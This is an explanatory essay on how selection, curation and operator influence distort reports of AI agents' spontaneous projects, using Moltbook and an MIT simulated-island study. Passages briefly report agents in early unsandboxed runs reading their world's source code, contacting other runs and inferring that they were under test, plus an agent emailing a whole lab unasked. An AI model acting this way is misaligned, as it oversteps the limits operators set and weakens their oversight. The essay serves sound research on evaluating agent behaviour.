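# Selection and curation effects in reports of spontaneous projects by AI agents

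## What a report of a spontaneous project claims

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, and usually with memory files, so that it can act over many steps. Most agents work on tasks that people give them, but some have reportedly taken up projects of their own, such as founding a religion, building a monument or starting a campaign. A spontaneous project is a multi-step activity that an agent takes up although no instruction named it. Reports of such projects interest researchers because they might show what a model is inclined to do when nobody directs it, and perhaps whether it can form a goal. The reports are hard to judge because the public usually sees only the runs that somebody kept and the excerpts that somebody picked. A run is one start-to-finish operation of an agent from a fixed starting state. The result may also reflect intervention by the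 operator, the person or team that sets up the agent, pays for it and can intervene in it.

The best-known case comes from Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post on and humans to watch. Within days the forum had a lobster-themed religion, Crustafarianism, which the blogger Scott Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*. An agent named Memeothy was the First Prophet, the first 64 agents to join became prophets who could write verses of scripture, and the faith had five tenets. Memeothy's owner said that it all happened "while I slept", but Alexander suspected that a human had helped to keep the religion going.

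The phrase "while I slept" suggests that no human wrote the posts and that nobody asked for a religion. Many readers will also take it to mean that the model tends to start such projects, or even that the agent wanted a church. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and working out what evidence requires knowing why an agent does anything while its owner is asleep.

### How an agent runs without a task

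A language model produces nothing until a program sends it text. When an agent is "left alone", software therefore keeps sending it text that somebody wrote or chose beforehand. The agent's setup consists of the instructions, tools, memory templates, environment and automatic messages it receives before a run. OpenClaw, the open-source framework for which Moltbook was made, is a convenient example because its developers publish most of these parts.

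The first part is the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before any message. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the framework builds a new one for every run. The prompt has fixed sections on tools, safety and follow-through (the agent should act on requests and continue until it is done or blocked). Below these, the framework inserts text files from the agent's workspace, by default up to 12,000 characters from each file and 60,000 in total.

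One of those files, SOUL.md, is the persona file, which sets out the agent's character and interests. The default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begins by telling the agent that it is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". It then asks the agent to have opinions and preferences, and ends by inviting it to revise the file as it learns who it is. The template also restrains the agent by asking it to check before it takes public actions that nobody requested. All of this is still instruction, since OpenClaw's guide to writing persona files treats SOUL.md as the high-priority layer for tone and goals. An operator who leaves the default unchanged has therefore already asked the agent to discover who it is.

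The model retains nothing between sessions, and under OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* the agent's only continuity comes from its files, which include daily notes and a longer-lived MEMORY.md. If an agent writes on Monday that it is building a church, the model can be shown that note again on Tuesday, and from outside this can look like determination. The template also mentions a first-run file, BOOTSTRAP.md, which the agent follows to work out who it is and then deletes, so anyone who inspects the workspace a week later will not find it.

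Something must also start each turn. In experiments, the program often answers every turn with a fixed message such as "continue", so the model never reaches a natural end. Agents in everyday use more often have a heartbeat, a timer that starts a turn at regular intervals without a human message. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the default interval is 30 minutes, and the framework sends a fixed prompt as though a user had typed it. The developers now call that prompt "intentionally narrow". The agent follows any notes left for it and otherwise stays silent, and an operator who wants more initiative has to switch it on. In May 2026, an earlier version of the page called the default "intentionally broad" and described nudging the agent to consider outstanding tasks, although the prompt printed there was already fairly restrictive. That version also had the model decide what to do when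 the workspace held no heartbeat checklist. Reporting that an agent used "default settings" therefore conveys little without a version number.

*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how Moltbook used the heartbeat to bring agents back to the site. The owner sends the agent a link to a file on Moltbook, and the agent follows the instructions in it. One instruction has the agent add an entry to its own heartbeat list, telling it to fetch another file from Moltbook and follow it if at least four hours have passed since the last visit. An agent that joined this way had no assignment to found anything, but it had a standing instruction to return to a forum and do what the forum told it to do. Its owner could be asleep while it did so. The owner's remark may well be true, but it doesn't establish what the agent was responding to.

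### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim a report can make is that an agent, and not a person, did what the report describes. Even this takes more than a screenshot to establish. Cohney (2026), in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, points out that the posting commands were meant for agents but that nothing stopped a human from typing them. Account verification was not reliable either. A Moltbook account under the name of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, carried a confirmation from the real Grok's Twitter account, but somebody later admitted to having arranged this with an exploit. What agents write about themselves is even weaker evidence. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an agent that thanked another for a better way of working and recalled how it "used to spend weeks" debating software architecture, when agents of its kind had existed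 for only a few weeks. A post alone does not show that the agent did what it describes; that requires the file, the transaction or the log of tool calls. Attributing the post itself to an agent requires a log that ties the words to the model's output. Crustafarianism consists largely of posts and scripture, so it mostly lacks this second kind of record.

A stronger claim is that the behaviour occurred without an instruction naming it. To support this, a report needs to include the whole setup and every message the operator sent during the run. Cohney notes that an owner can write a religion into SOUL.md for entertainment, in as much detail as they like. On Moltbook, an agent named Captain Clawd talked like a pirate, presumably because its owner had asked it to. Other cases are less clear. AI-Noon, an agent whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, began to comment on the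 forum's affairs in the manner of a Muslim jurist. Its owner may never have asked for legal opinions, but the setup pointed towards them. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, which alarmed some human observers until it emerged that its own user had made the app it favoured. Even if no instruction named the behaviour, a report may still describe a project that the setup had all but suggested.

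The distinction between choosing a goal and choosing the means to it matters here too. The Bau Lab at Northeastern University runs several OpenClaw agents. Its *OpenClaw AI Agents* reports that when the agents needed email, they installed a mail program, configured it and began sending messages, though nobody had told them how. The agents showed striking initiative in how they got email, but whether the project was spontaneous depends on whether anybody had told them to get it.

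A report may also claim that the behaviour is a tendency of the model, meaning that the model does this sort of thing at an appreciable rate across runs and setups. One case cannot establish this, however well documented. The report needs to give the number of runs, or hours of running, from which the case came. It also needs runs under other personas and operators, and preferably with other models for comparison. An ablation, which repeats the experiment with one component removed, such as the persona file, helps to show what that component contributed.

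Alexander makes a claim of this strength when he writes that AIs without human tasks start founding religions wherever they are. His evidence goes beyond Crustafarianism. Adele Lopez had earlier described a family of vague faiths, full of spirals and awakening light, that chatbots developed in conversation with users, and agents on Moltbook founded a second church, Emergence, and many smaller ones. Cohney likewise thinks that bots drift towards the cosmic when left running for long enough. A theme that appears both in private chats and on a public forum is better evidence than any single church. But the agents on Moltbook read one another's posts, and those that kept the default persona file had all received the same invitation to become someone, so fifty small religions founded there amount to far fewer than fifty independent observations.

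The strongest claim is goal formation, which means that the agent came to hold an aim its setup did not supply, and that the aim then guided its behaviour when circumstances changed. It is not a claim about consciousness. Astral Codex Ten suggests a practical way to assess it, which is to ask whether what agents say on the forum has real causes and real effects. If a religion forbids tool calls on the Sabbath, do its members stop using tools that day in their ordinary work and delay some programmer's project? If an agent complains of hating its cryptocurrency job, and its owner later lets it choose between a crypto site and a drop-shipping shop, does it choose the shop? Several agents had announced a strike for 1 March, and Alexander wrote that even a small one would count for something. Under tests like these, it matters much less whether an aim is real or thoroughly role-played, just as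 someone playing a barbarian warlord is a real warlord to the town if they raise a horde and depose the mayor.

That argument helps more in deciding whether an aim is operating than in deciding whose aim it is. The app behind Eudaemon_0's campaign was real, but it belonged to the user. So a report needs evidence about the setup as well as evidence of effects. Persistence alone is also a poor guide to whether an agent has an aim. Eudaemon_0 picked up the Islamic concept of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from AI-Noon and began to mention it everywhere. Alexander guesses that the messaging app kept AI-Noon's words permanently in Eudaemon_0's prompt, which would explain the repetition without any aim. A better test is to delete the note, block the usual route or offer a competing task, and see whether the agent still works towards the same end by other means.

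Most Moltbook projects would not have got as far as such a test. Alexander observed that the agents were much better at starting things than at continuing them, and connected this with the limits of a leading model, which could then complete roughly four-hour tasks half the time. For this reason, he suspected that humans had helped the churches that lasted. The inference was fair in early 2026, but it is weaker for later models, which can work on a task for much longer.

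### From the run to the reader

A series of choices shapes what a reader learns about the agent's behaviour. Selection is any process that makes some runs or excerpts more likely to be reported than others, and curation is selection done deliberately by an operator, author or editor. The table shows the stages of a report from start to finish.

| Stage | What happens | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
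| Runs started | An operator writes a setup and launches one run or many | The setup nudges the agent; nobody records the number of runs |
| Runs kept | The operator drops runs that stall, crash or bore, and may step in to rescue others | Failures go unreported; nudges during the run disappear from view |
| Excerpt chosen | Somebody picks a few posts or screenshots from a long log | Cherry-picking |
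| Report posted | The operator publishes the excerpt with a story around it | The story leaves out the setup and the interventions |
| Report amplified | Votes, shares and rankings lift some reports above others | The strangest or best-promoted story wins |
| Report retold | Journalists and essayists summarise what they have read | Doubts drop out and the claim grows stronger |

On Moltbook the first stage was very large. Willison's screenshot of the home page for his 30 January post showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts, so at least nine in ten agents had not started a thread, and nobody wrote stories about those. The agent that founded a church came from this pool of tens of thousands. How far such a case should move a reader depends on its likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another), and a large pool can bring that ratio close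 to one.

Operator influence, meaning whatever the operator contributes to the behaviour, can affect more than one row of the table. It can enter through the setup, a message partway through, a decision to restart, or outright authorship of the post. Amplification comes later and is easier to see. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king of Moltbook and collected 316,416 upvotes, more than there were agents on the site, while a meme coin in its honour was on sale. A reader who sorted the forum by popularity would have seen Shellraiser first and learned something about its owner. The pattern seems to have been general. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) could not trace any of six viral phenomena on the site to a clearly autonomous agent.

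Retellings change what is being claimed mostly through their choice of verbs. Fortune (2026) mentioned questions about the validity of Moltbook's content in the same passage in which it listed the religion, its tenets and its holy book. Michigan Public (2026) said in a single sentence, without qualification, that some bots had formed the religion. Both are defensible as descriptions of what was on the site. But people "form" or "found" a religion on purpose, so these verbs suggest something close to goal formation, when the evidence barely supports the first of the four claims. Retellings also change details. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* names the founder as an agent called RenBot, not Memeothy, so anyone who wanted to check the logs would first have to find out which agent's logs to request. Much of the article considers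 whether Crustafarianism qualifies as a religion before it turns to whether humans steered it.

### Two ways to be wrong

One error is to mistake a performance for goal formation. People then look inside the model for a motive that is written in a text file on somebody's computer, and developers or regulators may work on the wrong cause. The error also rewards people who stage such projects. Alexander was sure that a human had orchestrated the Shellraiser affair. The coin attached to it had a nominal value of $4.35 million, a figure he did not believe, but which shows that the attention served to promote the coin.

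The opposite error is to dismiss a real tendency because the first reports of it were poor. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article that found "more puppetry than autonomy" on the site. In that article, Cobus Greyling of the software company Kore.ai maintains that nothing happens there without explicit human direction. People did set up the accounts and personas, but "explicit" is too strong, because a heartbeat can start an agent when nobody is directing it, and an instruction to visit a forum every four hours doesn't specify what to post. Cohney thinks humans probably drove the most viral posts, but finds the quieter activity the most interesting part of the site. Li also warns against dismissing everything on the site as fabrication.

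A bad report is little evidence for or against the thing it reports. Early reports of any real tendency are likely to be bad, since hobbyists who let agents run unattended seldom keep research-grade records. The tendency, if there is one, may also look much duller than founding a church. One of the Bau Lab's agents, Mira, started out by sending unsolicited emails to everyone in the lab before anybody told it to stop. That story also comes from the people who run the agent, without a description of the setup or a count of runs. It deserves the same questions as Crustafarianism, even though nobody found it strange enough to share.

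## Calculate what a chosen transcript can show

The illusionist Derren Brown once tossed ten heads in a row on television and claimed to have influenced every toss. According to NRICH, a mathematics project at the University of Cambridge, Brown had tossed the coin on camera until ten heads in a row came up, then broadcast only those ten tosses. Filming took about ten hours. The chance of getting ten heads in ten tosses is 1 in 1,024, but a person who keeps tossing until ten heads come up in a row needs 2,046 tosses on average. The clip was genuine, but it did not support his claim. A transcript of an agent founding a religion can mislead in the same way, and a reader can estimate by how much.

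### The chance of at least one striking run

Suppose an agent does something striking in a proportion p of its runs, and an operator launches N independent runs. The chance that none of them shows the behaviour is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an agent does something in 1% of runs (p = 1%), the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 9.6% for 10 runs, about 50% for 69 and about 95% for 300, so an operator who launches 300 runs will very probably have an example to report. On a forum with 32,912 agents, as Moltbook had when Willison took his screenshot, a behaviour shown by one agent in ten thousand would have a 96% chance of appearing at least once, if the agents acted independently.

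In practice p varies with the persona and the prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the general form of the calculation, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), to estimate how likely a rare failure is once a model handles very many queries. If the chances are unequal, the simple formula with the average p gives too low a result. Suppose an operator runs 300 setups, of which 299 never produce a religion and one, with a different persona file, produces one 95% of the time. That operator is about as likely to get a story as one running 300 identical agents at 1% each, and a reader who sees only the story can't tell which happened. Copying between agents, as on Moltbook, lowers the result because it reduces the number of independent runs.

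### How selection shrinks the likelihood ratio

A reader multiplies their prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose a model with a tendency to found religions does so in 20% of runs, and a model without the tendency does so in 1%. If the reporter picked one run beforehand and would have published it whatever happened, a religion in that run gives a ratio of 0.20 / 0.01 = 20.

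Now suppose the reporter launches N runs and shows a success whenever there is one. The reader learns only that at least one of the N runs contained a religion, so the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − 0.8^N) / (1 − 0.99^N). The last column of the table shows the updated probability for a reader who initially gave the tendency a 10% chance.

| Runs (N) | Chance of a story with the tendency | Chance of a story without it | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
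|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20 | 69% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 9.6% | 9.3 | 51% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63.4% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 95.1% | 1.05 | 10.5% |

If the model has the tendency, the chance of getting a story is close to its maximum after two dozen runs, while the chance for a model without it keeps rising. A quick check is therefore to multiply the number of runs by the rate expected without the tendency. For 300 runs at 1%, the product is 3, and the transcript is almost no evidence of the tendency. If the rate were one in a million, the product would be 0.0003, and the ratio of the two chances would still exceed 3,000. Selection makes a transcript useless as evidence only when a model without the tendency would do the same thing now and then.

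Publishing several successes adds little evidence if they were picked from many runs. Three successes in three runs fixed in advance give a likelihood ratio of 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. Three successes picked from 300 runs give a ratio of about 1.7, because a model without the tendency would produce at least three successes in 300 runs 58% of the time.

A chosen transcript leaves out what happened in the other runs. If the reporter disclosed that exactly one run in 100 had contained a religion, the evidence would count against the 20% hypothesis by more than 70 million to one. Without that count, the same transcript favours the hypothesis by a ratio of 1.6. This helps with a puzzle that the statistician Philip Dawid raised and Senn (2008) discusses. In Bayesian statistics, a conclusion about a quantity is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity before or after looking at the data, because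 the conclusion already accounts for all the data. Somebody with the logs of all 100 runs can therefore ignore how the reporter chose the highlight, but somebody with only the highlight has to take that choice into account.

People correct for selection, but too little. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 students play a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of the balls in a yellow one. A sender saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and earned more the more strongly a receiver believed the urn was red. In the simplest version, the sender could show the receiver one ball.

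When only one ball was available, receivers who saw an A should have put the probability of a red urn at 0.82, and that was their average guess. With fifty balls to choose from, a sender with a yellow urn has at least one A 99.5% of the time, so an A from a fully selective sender should leave the probability near 0.50. The average guess was 0.64. Some of this optimism was reasonable, because a minority of senders declined to show misleading balls, but guesses in the fifty-ball version were still about ten points too high on average given what the senders actually did. These receivers knew how many balls the sender could choose from and learned the true colour after every round, whereas readers of a viral post usually don't know the number of runs or how the last such story turned out.

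### When nobody states the number of runs

A reader who doesn't know N can list plausible values and average over them, but has to average the chances of a story, not the ratios. If 1, 10, 100 and 300 runs seem equally likely under either hypothesis, the average chance of a story is 77% with the tendency and 42% without it, a ratio of 1.8. Averaging the four ratios in the table would give 8, which is far too high because operators with many runs produce most of the stories.

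It can be easier to work backwards from the ratio to the number of runs. With the same rates, the ratio drops to 3 at about 40 runs and to 2 at 69. The reader can then ask whether the reporter, or everyone who might have posted such a story combined, could easily have done that many runs. The price of a run or the size of the platform often makes the answer obvious. If the answer is yes and nobody will give a count, it is prudent to treat the ratio as close to 1.

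The number of transcripts shown is a poor guide to N. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a sender who can omit data when the receiver cannot verify how much there was. It concludes that the sender does best, roughly, by claiming more than is true and disclosing enough evidence to imitate an honest sample in which that claim holds. Ten well-chosen transcripts with a few dull ones mixed in could look just like a fair sample.

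Scientists call this problem publication bias. *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* (Scargle, 1999) defines it as a study's chance of being published depending on its results. Robert Rosenthal's *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* describes the extreme case, in which journals print the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance and the other 95% stay in file drawers. Rosenthal's remedy was to calculate how many unpublished null results it would take to cancel out the published finding. If that number was implausibly large, the finding seemed safe.

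Scargle objects that Rosenthal's calculation assumes the hidden studies average zero, when removing the positive results makes the rest average below zero. He imagines 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist, of which only the 50 most positive are published. Together, those 50 give a p-value of about 10^−48, which appears to rule out chance. By Rosenthal's method, it would take 78 hidden studies for each published one to cancel this result, but there are only 19, and the effect is still spurious. Readers can make the same mistake with agents by assuming that it would take thousands of dull runs to explain away a spectacular one, when a few dozen may be enough.

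### Undisclosed human authorship

The calculations so far assume that the agent produced everything in the transcript. Suppose instead that a person secretly writes the striking part in 5% of runs, whether or not the model has the tendency. If the model has the tendency, a single run fixed in advance now yields a striking transcript with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595. The ratio of the two probabilities falls from 20 to about 4.

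A 5% rate of human-written transcripts across all runs means that people wrote 84% of the striking ones if the model lacks the tendency. Selection weakens the evidence further, and with ten runs to choose from the likelihood ratio is about 2.

The possibility that a human wrote the transcript also limits how much evidence a strange behaviour can provide. Even if models without the tendency never show the behaviour, the ratio in this example rises only to 0.24 / 0.05 = 4.8, because the 5% of human-written transcripts remains. The ratio could not exceed 20 even if the tendency produced the behaviour every time. So for very strange stories, a reader gains more from evidence about who wrote the words than from further proof that the words are strange.

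### Choices within a run and before it

A reporter can truthfully say that there was only one run and still have selected heavily from it, just as Brown's ten heads came from a single session. An agent that runs for thirty hours produces 1,800 minutes of text. If one minute in a thousand reads like a revelation, the chance that the log contains at least one such minute is about 83%. This figure is rough because it treats the minutes as independent, and an agent that reads its own notes tends to return to a theme. But that habit can also turn one odd remark into an hour of quotable material.

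The reporter also decides what counts as striking, often after reading the log. Suppose that any of twenty kinds of project, including a religion, a monument and a strike, would have made a good story. Suppose also that a model with no tendency produces each kind in 1% of runs, while a model with a tendency produces one kind in 20% of runs and each of the others in 1%. If nobody said beforehand which kind that would be, and all twenty are equally likely, the chance of a religion in one run of the model with a tendency is (1/20 × 20%) + (19/20 × 1%), or 1.95%. A religion is therefore evidence of a tendency with a likelihood ratio of about 2, whereas the ratio would be 20 if religion had been named beforehand.

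Psychologists have studied such choices as "researcher degrees of freedom". Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect and let the researcher keep whichever analysis gave a significant result. The researcher could choose which outcome to use, whether to collect more data, whether to control for gender and which conditions to compare. Together, these choices raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 60.7%. The three psychologists also ran a real experiment and used such choices to "find" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger.

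Stopping when the result looked good had a large effect by itself. In another simulation, a researcher who began with ten observations per group and tested again after each new one found a false effect 22% of the time. An operator who leaves an agent running until something happens, then stops the run and writes it up, does much the same. Simmons and colleagues thought that ambiguous choices and a wish for a result were enough to explain such behaviour, without malice.

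Agent experiments offer more choices than most psychology experiments and are much cheaper, with each attempt taking seconds and costing pennies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present them as a check on robustness, and readers of the published work would not see the discarded prompts. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) raises the same concern about studies in which models stand in for human respondents, and suggests that such choices may help to explain why those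 studies disagree.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. It offers less protection here than in a clinical trial. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model repeatedly and revise the analysis after each attempt, so a researcher may have seen the results before registering the plan. Vaccaro's template therefore also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried during development.

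The choice of run matters even when the prompt, model and task stay the same. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that an agent's average score over a benchmark moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. Some of that variation remained at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model choose its most probable next word every time. Both results come from tests with a defined task and a scoring rule. Runs of an agent with no task can diverge in more ways, so there is little reason to expect them to be more alike.

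### Bounds for small samples

Some reporters state a count, but a small one. If an agent started a religion in three runs out of three, its true rate of doing so could still be as low as 37%, using a one-sided 95% bound. This bound is the lowest true rate at which a result this extreme would still occur 5% of the time. If the rate is r, three successes in three runs have probability r³, and setting r³ = 0.05 gives r = 0.37.

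The reverse calculation applies to a behaviour that never appears. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived it for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The highest rate still compatible with zero cases in n patients satisfies (1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 0 of 13 runs, r is about 21%, so 13 runs without the behaviour cannot rule out that it occurs in one run out of five.

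*Missing data as data* gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If n observations contain no cases, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n, or 1% for 300 runs. This reverses the calculation from the start of the section. If the rate were 1%, 300 runs would produce at least one case 95% of the time.

Small samples can still be useful for comparisons. Imagine that the behaviour appeared in 3 of 3 runs with a certain persona file and in 0 of 13 without it. If the file made no difference, all three successes would land in the three runs with the file only once in 560 times. (How many runs a planned study needs is a question for its design.)

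All these bounds assume that the stated runs are the only ones and that the operator fixed their number beforehand. An operator who keeps going until three runs in a row succeed will eventually get them if the success rate is above zero. At a true rate of 20%, this takes 155 runs on average, by the same formula that gives 2,046 tosses for Brown's ten heads. If the report then mentions only the last three runs, the 37% bound is invalid.

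### Whether one transcript proves that a behaviour is possible

A chosen transcript can prove that a behaviour is possible, regardless of how many runs were discarded, if the log shows that the model produced the words and actions. For some claims, that is enough. A valid mathematical proof remains valid even if 10,000 earlier attempts failed, and one authentic log of an agent spending money unasked would refute a developer who had promised that it never does. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of even one bad output because, for the most serious risks, a single failure can be catastrophic.

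For most spontaneous projects, though, few people doubted that the behaviour was possible. A language model normally draws each word from a range of candidates with different probabilities, so many texts have some small chance of appearing. Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses to the same queries and found many queries that produced the behaviour in question with a probability above zero but below 1%. Some were requests for dangerous instructions that the model refused on most attempts. A transcript of an agent writing scripture therefore shows only that the rate is above zero.

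The transcript shows that the behaviour is possible for a model combined with its setup and anything the operator did along the way. It does not show how often the behaviour occurs or what produced it. Another operator who runs the same model with a different persona file may never see it. A transcript can also prove that an agent can found a church without proving that it can form the goal of doing so.

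A single transcript could in principle support even the claim about goals, if it recorded how the agent behaved when circumstances changed. Suppose that after somebody deleted its notes, an agent with an aim would always return to its project, and an agent without one would return in one out of ten cases. Without an aim, five independent returns in one run would have a probability of 1 in 100,000. Even if that transcript were the best of 300 runs, the likelihood ratio in favor of an aim would be more than 300, provided that nobody had written the agent's part. If someone had written it without disclosing this in 5% of runs, the ratio could be at most 20 for a single run chosen in advance, and almost exactly 1 for the best of 300.

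## Count the runs behind the story

The calculations in the previous section need the number of runs, which many reports give only in an appendix or not at all. After deciding what counts as one run, a reader can look for how many runs the operator started (the denominator), how many ended early, how many the operator left out of the results, and how many supplied a quotation or picture. Six quotations may come from six agents or from one, so it helps to label each with its run and, if the run was long, the hour. The last step is to count how many of the reported runs did what the main claim describes.

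### The MIT island study

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), provides nearly all of these numbers, so it makes a good worked example. The researchers put a coding assistant, which they called Eko, in control of a body on a simulated island and watched what it did. The island had raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score or objective. Eko received the position of every object as text, and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. Every hour, the program restarted Eko's session and put the objects back where they had been. Only Eko's files carried over, including a log of events and a file of techniques and beliefs.

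Eko did receive some direction. Its persona file described it as curious and fond of exploring, and included the sentence "You get bored easily." Whenever it ended its turn, the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Both texts encouraged activity in general, but neither mentioned towers, drawings or sport, so the activities that followed fit the definition of a spontaneous project.

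Cloos and colleagues report six groups of runs, using models from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT-5.5) and Moonshot AI (Kimi).

| Model | Runs | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without the persona file and with a shorter system prompt | 5 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 10 |

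The total is 54 runs and 1,100 hours. It excludes more than 200 one-hour tests in which the researchers assigned a goal, because the count covers only what agents do without one.

Cloos and colleagues mention short outages at the model providers but no abandoned runs. They also describe some early runs that are not in the results, but don't say how many. In those runs the agents had no sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Some agents read the source code of their world. Some found other runs in progress and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and started writing notes about what it was testing.

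The missing number matters little to the main result. All 13 Opus agents in the main group took up activities that nobody had assigned, so by the bound in the previous section, the rate for this setup is at least 79%. If another 13 runs had failed and gone unreported, the rate would still be one half. The researchers could have afforded that many, since they estimate that all the reported runs cost about $8,000, or very roughly $180 per 30 hours.

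The unreported runs matter more for claims about idleness. Cloos and colleagues found that the agent became less active in sessions lasting several hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing. Restarting the session every hour helped, so they made this part of the setup. Their system prompt also warned the agent not to waste time in an endless exchange with the automatic message. Each 30-hour run is therefore better understood as thirty one-hour sessions connected by notes, and the study doesn't show that an agent would stay busy for 30 hours without the restarts.

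### Which run each quotation comes from

The paper's opening figure shows one agent climbing the Spire (the island's highest point), spelling its name in cubes, building a heart in memory of a lost ring and bowling. In the caption, the researchers say only that the pictures come from one of 13 runs, but in the main text they identify the agent as agent 9.

Eight of the 13 agents reached the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Agent 9 arrived in hour 2. The figure also gives much more space to the first half of the run than to the second. Agent 9 laid out a new pattern on the ground every hour from hour 15 to hour 30, but the figure covers all of them in a single entry.

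A May 2026 version of the project's replay site, also called *Is this Machine Playing?*, opened with agent 9 as well. In that version, agent 9 spelled its name in the hour after it climbed the Spire, whereas the paper puts the climb in hour 2 and the spelling in hour 4. But the site also offered every agent's full 30-hour recording, so visitors could check the highlights against everything else.

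In the part of the paper that argues that Eko plays, the researchers label their examples by agent and hour, so a reader can count them. Of the 13 references, four are to agent 1, three each to agents 9 and 10, and one each to agents 6, 12 and 13. The other seven agents supply none. This would be a serious weakness if the examples were the only evidence, but the appendix catalogues all 682 episodes of play that an AI judge found in 23 of the runs, 495 of them from the 13 Opus agents in the main group. The researchers told the judge to be exhaustive and that it was acceptable to find nothing. They also had it flag especially surprising or memorable episodes as favourites, but the catalogue includes the rest.

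A curation rate is the share of output that somebody considers worth showing. In 2020, before agents of this kind existed, the data scientist Max Woolf estimated that about 30 to 40% of the tweets generated with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, were worth showing. At 35%, ten published tweets imply about 29 generated ones. A curation rate shows roughly how much the publisher discarded, but not how often any particular behaviour occurred, because the discarded material may contain duller examples of the same behaviour.

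A quotation from a long run should be identified by hour as well as by agent, because an agent can make a claim and later correct it. In its 22nd hour, agent 10 recorded that it had mastered juggling two blocks, with ten successful cycles out of ten, and built a "Juggler's Monument" to celebrate. It then attempted 50 cycles and finished them in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that it had been grabbing each block back just after releasing it, and that most of its earlier ten cycles had probably been false too. After adding a proper wait, it completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

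The agent added a correction to its log, but the original boast is still there because entries couldn't be deleted under the log's rules. Someone could quote that entry beside a picture of the monument, and both would be authentic even though the feat they commemorate had not happened.

### How much the runs differed

Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform. In its notes, it listed as "verified" that a jump lifted it only about two centimetres, and it advised against trying to climb. Other agents regularly climbed by jumping. Agent 12 drew on the ground instead, making a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat. It had the same model, instructions and island as agent 9. Much of the difference in climbing probably came from an early mistake that agent 12 wrote down and kept rereading.

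Only four of the 13 agents built a tower of ten or more blocks. Seven recorded that jumping before a throw sends a block higher, but the researchers credited only six with discovering why. To get credit, an agent had to explain that the block inherits the body's speed and run a test that ruled out the extra release height as the cause.

Some agents spent time doing nothing, notably agents 11 and 12. Agent 9 also did nothing for part of hour 17, when it had finished building a monument shaped like a spiral galaxy and answered one automatic message after another with a single full stop. The published timelines may understate such pauses, because the AI model that produced them was told to merge anything shorter than five minutes into a neighbouring activity.

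GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did much less on the island, although they had the same persona file. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. No Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground, and only one agent in the two groups reported reaching the Spire. The judge found an average of 38 episodes of play per Opus run, 22 per Kimi run and 15 per GPT-5.5 run. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files than the Opus agents did.

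A persona file that asks for curiosity is therefore not enough to produce such varied activity. It is less clear how much of the gap is due to the model, because each model ran inside its own coding program, with its own default prompt and tools. A Claude model also classified all the agents' activities. The results support a claim about Claude Opus 4.7 in this setup much better than a claim about what AI does when left alone.

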